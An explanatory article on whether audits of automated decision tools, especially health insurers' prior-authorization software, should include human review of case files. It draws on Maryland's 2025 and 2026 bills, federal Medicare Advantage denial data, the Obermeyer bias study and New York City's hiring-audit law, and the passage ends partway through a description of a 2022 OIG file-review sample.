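# Should audits of automated decision tools include human review of individual case files, and what can such audits detect?

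## What would a case-file requirement add to an audit?

An automated decision tool is software that makes, recommends or routes decisions about individual people. Lenders use these tools to assess loan applications, public agencies to assess benefit claims, hospitals to identify patients at risk, and health insurers to review treatment requests. Some tools use rules written by people, while others use rules learned from past data. One tool may handle every request that reaches an insurer or agency, so a fault can recur in thousands of cases before anyone notices. Lawmakers have begun to ask how outsiders should check these systems.

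There are two main ways to audit an automated decision tool. An aggregate audit judges the tool by statistics over many decisions, such as its accuracy, its denial rate or the differences between groups of people. In a case-file review, a qualified person reads the records behind individual decisions and judges whether each one was right. Statistics take little work once the data exist, and they can cover everyone. Reading files is slow, but the reader may find facts that were never entered in a database. A 2026 bill in Maryland would have required case-file review in any state audit of the software that health insurers use. Its few lines of text raise most of the questions that any such requirement has to settle.

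### How a request becomes a denial

A doctor who wants an insurer to pay for a scan, an operation or a nursing home stay often has to show that the patient needs it. Utilization review is the insurer's check on whether requested or delivered care is medically necessary and covered. It can happen before, during or after the care, and review beforehand is called prior authorization. Insurers do some reviews themselves and contract out the rest to pharmacy benefits managers (companies that run drug coverage) and private review agents.

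Typically, the request arrives with diagnosis and procedure codes and some clinical notes, and software compares it with the plan's written criteria. If the request meets them, the tool may approve it immediately. If not, the tool sends it to staff, and a clinician may then deny it. Some state law builds in this difference between approvals and denials. Under California's statute (AGORA's *California SB 1120*, 2024, an unofficial archive copy), a health plan's ordinary personnel may approve a request, but only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny or modify one on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer has five business days for most requests made before or during care, and 72 hours when the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health.

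Suppose a plan pays for an MRI scan of the lower back after six weeks of physiotherapy, or immediately if the patient shows signs of nerve damage. A patient in her second week of pain has a weak left leg, a sign of nerve damage. Her doctor mentions the leg in a scanned letter, but the request form carries only the code for back pain. The tool finds no record of six weeks of physiotherapy and marks the request as failing the criteria, and a hurried clinician denies it. This is a wrongful denial, because the request met the rules. Approving a scan for someone who met neither condition would be a wrongful approval. Wrongful denials have some chance of coming to light without an audit because the patient has a reason to complain, whereas hardly anyone complains about an approval.

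To apply either term, an auditor needs a reference standard, which is the judgment or outcome treated as the right answer. In the example, it could be a careful reading of the plan's own criteria, a spine specialist's opinion, the result of an appeal, or what later happened to the patient's leg. These can give different answers. A specialist who thinks the six-week rule is bad medicine may call a denial wrong even though it followed the rule, while a denial that broke the rule can look harmless if the leg recovers without a scan. An error rate is meaningful only if the auditor chose the reference standard beforehand, because the number of errors depends on that choice.

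### Sign-off, appeal and audit

Legislators and witnesses use "human review" for at least three different safeguards, and much of the confusion over the Maryland bill comes from this.

In human sign-off, a clinician looks at a request and takes responsibility for refusing it before the denial takes effect. Where the law requires sign-off, it is the only safeguard that covers every denial, but the clinician usually works quickly and can often see the tool's recommendation.

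Appeals happen afterwards and correct only the cases that patients or doctors bring. A 2025 act of the Texas Legislature requires a notice of denial to give the principal reasons and the clinical basis, and to explain how to appeal to an independent review organization. Another Maryland bill, the Maryland General Assembly's *AI Health Insurance Accountability Act of 2026* (2026), would have required insurers to provide human review of grievances over denials made with software. Its sponsor withdrew it on 23 February, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

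An audit reviews past decisions to learn how the tool behaves, and the patients whose files the auditor reads may not benefit directly. Its value is in checking other safeguards, such as clinician sign-off. If clinicians sign whatever the software produces, every denial letter still carries a clinician's name, and nobody inside the process has a reason to report a problem.

An auditor can examine the written criteria, the aggregate results or the individual files. In the MRI case, an auditor who reads the plan's criteria will find nothing wrong with them, because they include the exception for nerve damage. The aggregate results might show that denials of back scans rose when the tool was introduced, or that clinics that send scanned letters are denied more often than clinics that send structured data. Either pattern is a good clue, but it does not establish that any particular patient met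 the rule. An auditor who opens the file will find the letter and the mention of the weak leg, but cannot tell from that file alone whether the tool misses one such letter a year or one in ten.

### What Maryland had, and what the bill would have added

Maryland already had a law on the subject when the 2026 bill appeared. In 2025, House Bill 820 passed the House of Delegates 135 to 0 and the Senate 47 to 0, and the governor approved it on 20 May as Chapter 747 (Maryland General Assembly, *Health Insurance*, 2025). It took effect on 1 October.

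The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) applies to insurers, pharmacy benefits managers and review agents that use "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" for utilization review, so a company cannot avoid the bill by arguing that its software is too simple to count as AI. The company must ensure that the tool bases its determinations on the patient's own clinical history or circumstances, and not solely on a group dataset. The tool may not replace the health care provider in the review process or lead to unfair discrimination, and it must be open to inspection by the state's Insurance Commissioner for audits or compliance reviews. The company must also have the tool's performance, use and outcomes reviewed at least quarterly, and the tool revised if necessary. The section's last sentence states that the tool "may not deny, delay or modify health care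 services".

The same act changed the quarterly reports that insurers send to the Commissioner. Insurers must now state whether a software tool played a part in each category of adverse decision (the statutory term for a refusal of this kind). The regulator seems to have valued this change most. In a 2025 letter, which the insurers' trade body later quoted to the committee, the Maryland Insurance Administration supported HB 820 because it could help the agency interpret its data on appeals and grievances. The 2025 law gave the state some oversight of written criteria, by requiring them to comply with insurance law, and of aggregate results, through the reports and the quarterly reviews, but it does not require an auditor to open a patient's file.

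Terri Hill, a physician and the lead sponsor of HB 820, introduced a follow-up bill with eight other delegates on 13 February 2026. That bill, the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 1385* (2026), would have added two subsections to the existing section and kept the rest.

Subsection (e) would have required any audit or compliance review by the Commissioner to include a "human evaluation of a patient's medical records by a licensed health care professional". The professional would have had to consider the patient's specific circumstances, and the audit would have had to allow that person to "question, modify, or override" the tool's determination.

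Subsection (f) would have required each of the companies' own quarterly reviews to include a human evaluation of the "real-world health outcomes" of the tool's decisions. The company would have had to use the findings to make those decisions safer, more accurate and more responsive to patients' needs.

Subsection (e) called for a licensed professional and for medical records, which makes it a true case-file requirement. Subsection (f) called only for a human and for outcomes. An analyst could arguably have satisfied it with a table of hospital admissions among patients whose requests had failed, which would be an aggregate audit. The reference standards also differ. A reviewer under (e) would presumably check whether the tool's answer suited the patient in the file, while an evaluator under (f) would check how patients fared later. A patient who recovered without the MRI would count against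 the tool under (e) but in its favour under (f).

### The sponsor's case and the bill's fate

Hill's (2026) written testimony, *HB1385*, gave two main reasons. First, she wanted to ensure that the human in the process does not merely "rubber stamp" what the software produces, and she claimed in support that "up to 80% of service denials are reversed on appeal". She cited no source for the figure, and "up to" gives only the top of a range. The figure also covers only denials that were appealed, which may be the weakest ones. Her second reason, which bears more directly on case files, was that patients differ in biological, social and clinical ways that automated systems cannot fully capture. If she is right, someone will have to go back to the record to find some errors, because the data the tool used will not reveal them.

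Her testimony, though, mixes auditing with sign-off. She proposed requiring the "human-in-the-loop" to share the specialty of the doctor whose treatment is under review, and a human in the loop takes part in the decision itself. In *House Bill 1385* (2026), MedChi, the state medical society, requested a similar change, but to the audit. In *Testimony for HB1385*, Gorski supported the bill for the Maryland Legislative Coalition, arguing that no resident's care should depend on an algorithm without meaningful evaluation by a licensed professional. That describes sign-off, which HB 820 already appeared to guarantee.

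Opponents relied on the same confusion. In *House Bill 1385* (2026), the League of Life and Health Insurers of Maryland called the proposal duplicative because a human already makes every final decision under HB 820. This objection has some force against what several supporters believed they were asking for, but it is weak against the bill's text, because requiring a clinician to make each decision gives the state no way to find out whether clinicians decide well. The League made a stronger argument when it urged legislators to give the existing oversight time to work, since HB 820 had been in force for less than six months.

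In *HB 1385* (2026), a letter on behalf of a national network of technology companies, TechNet gave the most accurate reading of subsection (e). It noted that the subsection applied to audits and compliance reviews, not to every utilization decision, and accepted it as workable on that basis. TechNet objected that subsection (f) required an outcome evaluation every quarter for every tool, however low the risk. It also wanted to limit the Commissioner's inspections to "outputs and performance metrics", saying it was worried about exposing proprietary model designs. That wording might also have kept inspectors from seeing the medical records that subsection (e) was about.

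The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists only TechNet and the League as opponents of HB 1385; the other witnesses supported the bill, some with amendments. BillTrack50's *HB1385* (2026), a page on a commercial tracking service, lists the bill as dead on 13 April 2026. The General Assembly's *Health Maintenance Organizations*, a subject index last updated on 15 April, shows no committee report or vote after the committee hearing on 12 March, so the bill died in the House Health Committee when the session closed at midnight on 13 April. McQueen (2026), reporting for the AFRO newspaper, explained that bills that missed the deadline must start again in the next session. The index entry gives no reason for the bill's failure, so it doesn't show what the committee thought of case-file review.

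Maryland did legislate on insurers' decisions that year. House Bill 1563 requires insurers to report each quarter how many adverse decisions they issued, for what type of service, and whether software was involved, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, a law firm's survey (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). Some of this repeats HB 820. The Commissioner also gained express authority to investigate an insurer whose adverse decisions rise significantly, particularly for emergency care. In that session, the state strengthened its use of aggregate results but did not go ahead with case-file review.

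### What the text left open

HB 1385, which did not pass, gave officials little guidance on how to carry it out. In *Testimony for House Bill 1385*, Nyarko (2026), an engineering professor at Morgan State University who supported the bill, asked for more clarity on how audits and oversight should work.

The 2025 law requires that a tool be open to inspection but does not require the Commissioner to inspect it. Subsection (e) would have governed the content of any audit that took place, so it would not have required anyone to read case files in a year without audits. In its *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), the Maryland Department of Legislative Services assumed one new employee, at about $99,700 in the first year, though TechNet found it unclear who had to provide someone to read the files.

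The bill also does not specify how many files an auditor must review. It refers to "a patient's medical records", in the singular. This may just be drafting style, but read literally, it means an auditor could comply by opening one file.

There is also no rule for choosing the files. An auditor can draw a random sample, in which each file has a known chance of selection, and project the results to all the tool's decisions. The auditor can instead target files that look likely to contain errors, such as denials of costly care for very sick patients. Targeting should turn up more errors per hour of reading, but the share of errors in such a sample is not a reliable estimate of the share overall. Either method would have met the terms of subsection (e), and so would a set of files that the insurer picked itself. The choice between denials and approvals matters just as much, because a reader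 who receives only denials cannot find wrongful approvals.

In a blinded review, the reader has to judge the case independently, without knowing what the tool decided or how the case turned out. HB 1385 does not require blinding, and its wording suggests that the reader would see the tool's determination, since nobody can question or override a determination without seeing it. An auditor could still have the reader record a judgment from the file alone, then reveal the tool's decision for comparison. The bill would have allowed this procedure but would not have prompted anyone to use it.

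The oddest omission is that the bill would not have required companies to improve their tools in response to the licensed professional's findings under subsection (e). Subsection (f) required improvements, but only in response to the outcome evaluation in that same subsection. If the professional discovered that a tool ignored scanned letters, the bill would have let them override the decision in that one file, but it contained no duty to report the pattern, look for other patients with the same problem or repair the software. The Commissioner might have used general powers to order these things, and a statute does not have to settle every detail of method. But the bill did not direct anyone to write rules on sampling, blinding or follow-up, which determine whether a case-file review yields any knowledge about a tool.

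### Which determination, and whose decision?

Two further problems lie in what the bill did contain.

Maryland has barred automated tools from denying, delaying or modifying care since October 2025. HB 1385 would have kept that ban and, directly below it, required an auditor to examine determinations "made by" the tool. If insurers obey the ban, it is unclear which determinations the auditor would examine.

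The case files might be approvals, which a tool may still issue alone. The licensed professional would then spend the audit looking for wrongful approvals. These cost money and can expose patients to care they do not need, but Hill and her supporters came to the hearing for other reasons.

The determinations might instead be the steps before a human decision. The tool would mark a request as failing the criteria and route it to a clinician, who would deny it. This reading fits the bill's purpose best and gives the auditor a sensible task, checking whether the tool marked the request correctly. But "determination" is a strange word for a recommendation, and an insurer's lawyer could reply that only the clinician made a determination.

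"Determination" might also cover the clinician's own denial whenever software contributed to it. The audit would then test the person and the program together. Auditors who found a wrong denial in the sample could not tell which of the two had erred unless the file also recorded what the tool recommended, what information it had at the time and what the clinician did next. Neither HB 820 nor HB 1385 requires anyone to keep such a record. The confusion predates the 2026 bill, since HB 820 itself regulates how a tool makes "its determinations" and then bars the tool from making the most important ones.

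Auditors ordinarily report on decisions without changing them, but subsection (e) would also have let the auditor's reader override them. That could benefit a patient whose care is still possible, but only if her file happened to be in the sample. Others with the identical error would get nothing. By the time of an audit, the patient in the MRI example may have paid for the scan herself or gone without it for months. The bill has no provision on whether the insurer must then pay, whether it may contest the override, or whether anyone must tell the patient. Nothing limits the power to denials, so the reader could apparently have overridden a wrongful approval too, perhaps after the patient had received the care.

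Readers may also judge cases differently if their findings determine whether an insurer pays. In borderline cases, some would probably hesitate to reverse the insurer and others would lean towards the patient, and either tendency would shift the error rate that the audit reports. It would be cleaner for readers to record only whether each decision was right, and for a separate rule to send every denial they judge wrong back for prompt reconsideration by someone with authority to pay.

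### California and Texas

Maryland's 2025 law follows California's Senate Bill 1120 of 2024 almost clause by clause, including the bans on relying on a group dataset alone and on denial by software. California's law describes the human reviewer's role in more detail. A licensed clinician must determine medical necessity by considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. The clinician who decides the case therefore has a duty to read the file before the decision. The statute, in AGORA's copy, is less detailed on auditing. State departments may inspect the tool, companies must review its performance "periodically" (Maryland's law has "quarterly"), and the managed-care regulator must check compliance during its regular onsite survey of each plan and discuss the result in its report. California therefore requires some outside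 check, unlike Maryland, but the surveyors can decide whether to read any files to judge the tool.

The newer state laws mostly follow the same pattern. Silverboard and colleagues summarise insurance laws that six states passed in 2026, and none of the summaries includes an audit in which someone reads individual files. Indiana's law comes closest, but it again requires sign-off: an insurer may not rely on AI alone to downcode a claim (pay it at a cheaper billing code) unless a health care professional has reviewed the patient's medical record.

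Texas set stricter limits on the decision but left open what an audit should involve. As first filed, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025) would have barred insurers' review agents from using AI as the "sole basis" for a denial. The version that passed bars them from using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", and it defines such systems to include software that only suggests or recommends. The change is easy to miss because the sponsor's statement in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) and the Texas House of Representatives' *Major Legislation of the 89th Session* (2025) both still describe a ban on AI as the sole basis. The act took effect on 1 September 2025 and covers health plans issued or renewed from the start of 2026.

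The Texas insurance commissioner may "audit and inspect at any time" how a review agent uses these systems. The act names no method, so the commissioner could order a case-file review but doesn't have to. According to the sponsor's statement, the power exists to ensure compliance with the ban, and an audit for that purpose only has to establish whether software took part in the denial. Auditors might be able to do that from system logs, without learning what was wrong with the patient. A correct denial would fail the audit if a tool had recommended it, but the audit would not catch a clinician who wrongly refused the MRI scan without using a tool.

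## What can aggregate statistics detect, and what do they hide?

The simplest aggregate statistic about a tool is its accuracy, the share of all its decisions that match the reference standard. A tool that an insurer reports to a regulator as 98% accurate can still be wrong in many of its denials, because accuracy counts approvals and denials together and most requests deserve approval.

### Accuracy and wrongful denials

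Suppose a tool handles 100,000 requests, of which 95,000 meet the plan's rules and 5,000 do not. At 98% accuracy, it makes 2,000 errors. If all of them are wrongful denials, the tool denies the 5,000 requests that fail the rules and another 2,000 that meet them, so 2,000 of its 7,000 denials (29%) are wrong. If all of them are wrongful approvals, it denies only 3,000 requests, all correctly. If the errors are split evenly, 1,000 of its 5,000 denials (20%) are wrong. Accuracy is 98% in all three cases, and a tool that approved every request would still be 95% accurate.

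The assumption that nearly all requests deserve approval is plausible. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). An approval doesn't prove that the request met the rules. Still, when denials are this rare, wrongful denials that make up a tiny share of all requests can be a large share of denials.

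An auditor can avoid this problem by asking for separate error rates. In the worst case above, 29% of the denials are wrong, which matters to someone whose request has been denied. But the tool wrongly denies only 2.1% of valid requests (2,000 of 95,000), which matters to someone about to submit one. An insurer that publicized only one of these rates would presumably choose the lower one.

Calculating either rate requires someone to establish which denials were wrong. The easiest reference standard to obtain is the insurer's own archive of past decisions, but Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, warned against relying on it. Their brief summarises a study by four Stanford researchers of how insurers and hospitals use AI. They argued that a tool trained on an insurer's past decisions treats old denials as "true" signals of which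 care was appropriate, and so entrenches old mistakes.

Testing a tool against the archive causes the same problem. Suppose past reviewers wrongly denied 2,000 of the 95,000 valid requests and made no other mistakes. A new tool that repeats every past decision would score 100% for accuracy, while a tool that decides every request correctly would score 98%, so an insurer that chose the higher-scoring tool would buy the worse one. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, told KFF Health News that AI might "replicate a bad human system" because its training data come from that system.

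Missing information can also make a tool's agreement with earlier reviewers misleading. For example, according to Stanford Health Policy's summary of the study, tools that assess when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data on who could help the patient at home. If the earlier reviewers also lacked that information, they and the tool will tend to make the same mistakes, and each shared mistake will count as a success in the accuracy figure.

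The Stanford team described how such errors could arise but did not measure how often they do. Its assessments covered tools used by hospitals and clinics, and the team acknowledges in its brief that concrete evidence on how well AI works in insurance is still scarce. This is partly because many insurers do not document the accuracy of their models or test them for bias, so a regulator who asks for an accuracy figure may find that none exists. In a 2024 survey by state insurance commissioners, 37% of the large insurers surveyed nonetheless reported using AI for prior authorization.

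### Denial rates without a right answer

Auditors can avoid choosing a reference standard if they only count denials and compare the counts. The US health department's internal watchdog, its Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), did this in two June 2026 reports on Medicare Advantage patients who need further care after a hospital stay. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term care hospitals, which treat people with several serious conditions for weeks, and inpatient rehabilitation, which provides intensive therapy after a stroke, for example. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, which offer short-term nursing and therapy.

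The inspectors collected data on the requests that 19 insurers processed in June 2024. These insurers had 29.3 million members that year, or 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. They denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals, 54% for inpatient rehabilitation and 12% for skilled nursing. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, compared these rates with a denial rate below 8% across all services. That overall rate alone would not have revealed that insurers were refusing most requests for two kinds of care. Insurers do not yet have to report denials by service, though the federal agency that runs Medicare began a pilot this year and expects to require such data from 2027.

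Insurers also differed greatly from one another. The three largest denied more than most of their competitors, as these rates from Fierce Healthcare's *OIG* show:

| Insurer | Long-term care hospital requests denied | Inpatient rehabilitation requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| CVS Health (Aetna) | 80% | 51% |
| Humana | 72% | 54% |
| UnitedHealth | 71% | 66% |
| Other 16 insurers | 42% | 41% |

Some smaller companies had high denial rates too. Highmark Health denied 73% of its long-term hospital requests, but it received only 63 requests, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*. Six more or six fewer denials among those 63 would have moved its rate by almost ten percentage points.

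Denial rates for skilled nursing ranged from 0.4% at one insurer to 23% at another. Half of these requests went through naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that reviews requests for several insurers. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers reviewed requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, cited reporting by STAT that naviHealth uses AI to examine patients' care needs. But the inspectors sorted requests only by company and by service, so the gap between 14% and 9% does not separate the effect of any software from that of staff, contracts and written criteria.

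Differences between patients could also explain part of the gap. HHS OIG found that insurers and contractors denied 40% of skilled nursing requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, and 11% of the rest. If a contractor denied exactly those shares and nursing home residents made up a tenth of its requests, its overall denial rate would be 13.9%. That is almost the same as naviHealth's rate, yet the contractor would have treated neither group differently from insurers and contractors overall. naviHealth may not have had such a mix, but an auditor with request-level data could find out by comparing similar patients.

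HHS OIG did not say what denial rate insurers should have. In a passage that TechTarget quotes, the inspectors said extremely high or low rates might point to differences in policy or performance, such as how companies interpret coverage criteria. A 0.4% denial rate might mean that hospitals sent that insurer well-prepared requests, or that it hardly checked them. An 80% rate might be correct if four in five patients did not qualify. Finding out would require reading the requests, but the inspectors had only counts of decisions. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reported that the inspectors acknowledged they could not determine from the data alone how many denials were inappropriate.

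For-profit plans denied more than nonprofit ones, and denial rates were higher for more expensive types of care. The inspectors wrote that financial incentives may be part of the explanation. KFF gives the average payment in traditional Medicare as $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $16,000 for skilled nursing, the same order as the denial rates. This pattern suggests a financial motive, but doctors may also send more doubtful requests for the most intensive care, in which case an insurer without that motive would deny more of them too.

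Healthcare Brew's *Medicare Advantage organizations are denying some post-acute care at high rates* reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the inspectors had not considered why plans denied care and so could not attribute the denials to insurers' errors. The inspectors more or less agree, which is why HHS OIG will review case files, as it did for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* in 2022. The plan for the current series, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations’ Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care* (2024), includes a review of medical records for a sample of cases to establish how often insurers denied admissions that met Medicare's coverage rules. This third project began in May 2026, and the office expects to finish the series in fiscal year 2028. The counts took about two years from announcement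 to publication, so findings on wrongful denials may come four years after the decisions in the first two reports.

### What an overturned denial shows

Somebody looks at the case again in each appeal, so appeal results may help show how often denials were wrong. For skilled nursing, patients and their doctors appealed 18% of denials, and insurers overturned 95% of the denials they reconsidered. This doesn't mean that 95% of all the denials were wrong, because most were never appealed.

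Take 1,000 denials. At these rates, patients appeal 180 and insurers overturn 171, leaving nine that they uphold and 820 that nobody challenges. Assume that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. Then at least 171 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, which is 17%. If all 820 unchallenged denials were wrong too, the total is 991, or 99%. The appeals alone do not show where in that range the truth lies. The same arithmetic gives these results for the three kinds of care:

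| Type of care | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Lowest possible share of wrong denials | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |

The overturn rates are far apart, but the lowest possible shares are close together, at 17% of denials for skilled nursing and 13% for long-term care hospitals, because patients appealed skilled nursing denials less often. The order reverses when the shares are measured against all requests. Insurers denied a much smaller share of skilled nursing requests, so the 17% comes to about 2% of requests, while the 13% comes to about 8%. A legislator looking for the service with the most trouble would choose differently depending on which of these figures they saw.

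To narrow the range, an auditor needs to know something about the denials that nobody appealed. They may be the weaker cases, since a hospital has little reason to appeal for a patient who plainly does not qualify, and the true share would then be nearer the bottom of the range. But Mello and colleagues note that few people appeal partly because they have difficulty understanding the letters that follow a denial, and those people may have strong cases. HHS OIG said that the 95% figure raised concerns about the unchallenged denials, which is a fair concern and a reason to read some of those files.

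Even the lower figure depends on the assumption that an overturned denial was wrong. Often the second reviewer has more information than the first. Stanford Health Policy explains that insurers lack direct access to medical records and rely on summaries, often prepared by non-clinical staff in doctors' offices and hospitals. If a summary leaves out the therapist's notes and the hospital sends them with the appeal, both the denial and the reversal can be correct. AHIP told Healthcare Dive that many denials result from problems of this kind, such as doctors submitting incorrect information. The association has an interest in blaming the paperwork, and overturn rates cannot show how often paperwork is the cause. If new documents explained every reversal, every overturned denial would have been correct on the evidence available at the time, and the minimum would fall from 17% to zero.

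Whether such a case counts as an error depends on what the auditor wants to test. In the MRI example, the insurer already had the doctor's letter about the weak leg, so the denial was wrong regardless. If the letter had arrived only with the appeal, the tool would have decided correctly on the information it had, but the patient would still have met the rule all along and had to wait. An audit of the software should not count that case as an error, but an audit of the whole process probably should. To tell the two kinds of case apart, an auditor needs to know which documents the insurer had on the day of the denial, which an overturn rate does not show.

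KFF suggests that insurers may also overturn denials to protect their plans' star ratings, Medicare's public scores for quality. If an insurer upholds a denial, the appeal goes to an independent reviewer, and a reversal there can lower the plan's rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to grant them all. According to Healthcare Dive, UnitedHealth received 42% of the skilled nursing appeals and overturned 99.7% of the denials. That rate could result from very careless denials or from a decision to stop contesting appeals. In the second case, patients who never appealed would still have gone without coverage that they could probably have won.

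The other assumption, that upheld denials were right, is no safer, because the insurer is reviewing its own decision. The American Hospital Association's *OIG* (2018) reported on an earlier inspection, which found that independent reviewers overturned some denials that insurers had upheld. So the highest possible share could also be slightly above 99%.

Terri Hill claimed that appeals reverse up to 80% of denials. That number is believable as a rate for appealed denials in Medicare Advantage. The inspection that the American Hospital Association described found a rate of 75% for 2014 to 2016, and Mello and colleagues cite a study that found nearly 82%. But 80% is too low as a maximum, since the skilled nursing rate was 95% and one insurer overturned 86% of the rehabilitation denials it reconsidered, though another overturned only 14%. These are also national figures from a federal programme,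 whereas Hill's bill concerned state-supervised insurers.

The number missing for her purpose is the appeal rate. If patients appeal one denial in ten and insurers overturn 80% of those, by the same arithmetic between 8% and 98% of all denials were wrong. Her figure is good evidence that appealing is worthwhile, but it cannot establish that most denials are mistakes or that software caused them.

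### A bias that no single file contained

Some faults show up only when an auditor compares many people. The best-known example comes from *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, *Science*, 2019), which examined a commercial score that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex needs extra help from nurses and easier access to appointments.

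To predict who would benefit, the developers had the tool estimate each patient's medical costs for the coming year from past insurance claims. Race was not an input. Predicting costs seems reasonable at first, because very sick people tend to need expensive care and cost data are plentiful.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, together with their health records and costs. They first checked the scores against costs, which the tool was meant to predict, and found that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. By that measure the tool treated the two groups alike, and an aggregate audit that stopped there would have passed it.

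The researchers then compared the score with health. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration by the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. This happened because the tool correctly predicted lower spending on Black patients, and the hospital treated lower spending as lower need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less because they received less care, for reasons that included poorer access and lower trust in the health system.

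The researchers simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A clinician auditing the file of one Black patient who fell just short of the threshold would find the diagnoses in order, the claims complete, and the next year's costs close to the prediction. The clinician might well think that someone this ill deserves extra help, but any cut-off will leave some sick people just below it. Nothing in the file shows that a White patient with the same score would typically have one fewer chronic condition. Comparing the file with one White patient's would not show this either, because two individuals can differ for many reasons. The pattern appears only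 in the averages, and a reviewer who read enough files to calculate them would be doing an aggregate audit by hand.

The hospital did something close to this experiment. It referred patients with somewhat lower scores to their own doctors, who could use what they knew about each patient when considering them for the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias.

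The researchers still needed the records, because they could not have measured illness from the score and the costs alone. Their audit succeeded because they compared the tool with a second reference standard, health, which its developers had not used. Statistics on the original target would not have revealed the problem.

The study's data are more than ten years old, so its numbers should not be read as a description of current tools. The manufacturer reproduced the finding in its own data on about 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. New York State's insurance and health regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth, within days of publication. In 2021 Obermeyer and other researchers published a playbook to help organisations look for the same fault, a mismatch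 between what a tool predicts and what its users care about. A 2024 federal rule required health providers and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination in the tools they use for patient care, but let them choose how.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The required test consists entirely of group statistics, broken down by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

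For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who go forward, and then calculates:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

If a tool selects 120 of 400 men and 63 of 300 women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants instead of the selection rate. The city set no pass mark, but auditors often compare the ratio with 0.8, a threshold from 1978 federal guidelines.

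The calculation takes little effort, and anyone with the data can repeat it. It would also catch a disparity that no recruiter could notice from a single application. But the formula doesn't account for who was qualified, so the 0.70 could come from a biased tool or from a difference between the men and women who applied. An employer could also raise it to 0.93 by turning away 30 more men at random, which would lower the men's rate to 22.5% without helping any women.

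A fault that affects every group equally does not show up in the impact ratio. Suppose the tool cannot read scanned CVs and rejects everyone who sends one. If men and women send them equally often, and the tool advances the other applicants at equal rates, the impact ratio is 1.0. The employer can publish that result and comply with the law while the tool rejects qualified people. An auditor who read a few of the rejected applications would have a good chance of spotting the problem.

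## What have reviews of individual files found, and what can a file not show?

Four years before its 2026 counts of Medicare Advantage denials, HHS OIG tried to find out how many denials were wrong. It hired professionals to review the files for a random sample of denials and judge whether each request had met Medicare's rules. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, reviews some denials in its annual audits of insurers, but it does not calculate what share were wrong.

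### How the inspectors chose and read the files

The inspectors asked 15 of the largest insurers, which covered nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage members, to list every denial they had issued from 1 to 7 June 2019. Only 12,452 of the 282,830 denials listed were refusals of prior authorization. The rest were payment denials, in which an insurer refuses to pay a doctor or hospital for care the patient has already received. The inspectors drew 250 files of each kind.

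They used a stratified random sample, sorting the denials into seven groups by kind and by how many denials the insurer had issued, then drawing files at random from each group. They took relatively few files from the insurers with the most denials to avoid overloading them. The two insurers with the most prior authorization denials supplied 50 files out of 5,177, while the nine with the fewest supplied 120 out of 2,514. The estimates are weighted to correct for this, so each file from those two insurers counts as about 104 denials, and each file from the other nine as about 21.

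The file review removed 70 of the 500 cases from the study before anyone had judged them, and 67 of those were payment denials. Some were duplicates of the same claim. In others, the insurer already paid the provider a fixed amount per patient, and the "bill" only recorded a visit. Some providers had wanted a denial because they needed one before they could bill another insurer. Based on these exclusions, the inspectors estimated that only 160,378 of the 270,378 payment denials on the lists were eligible. A denial rate calculated from the lists alone would have included the other 110,000.

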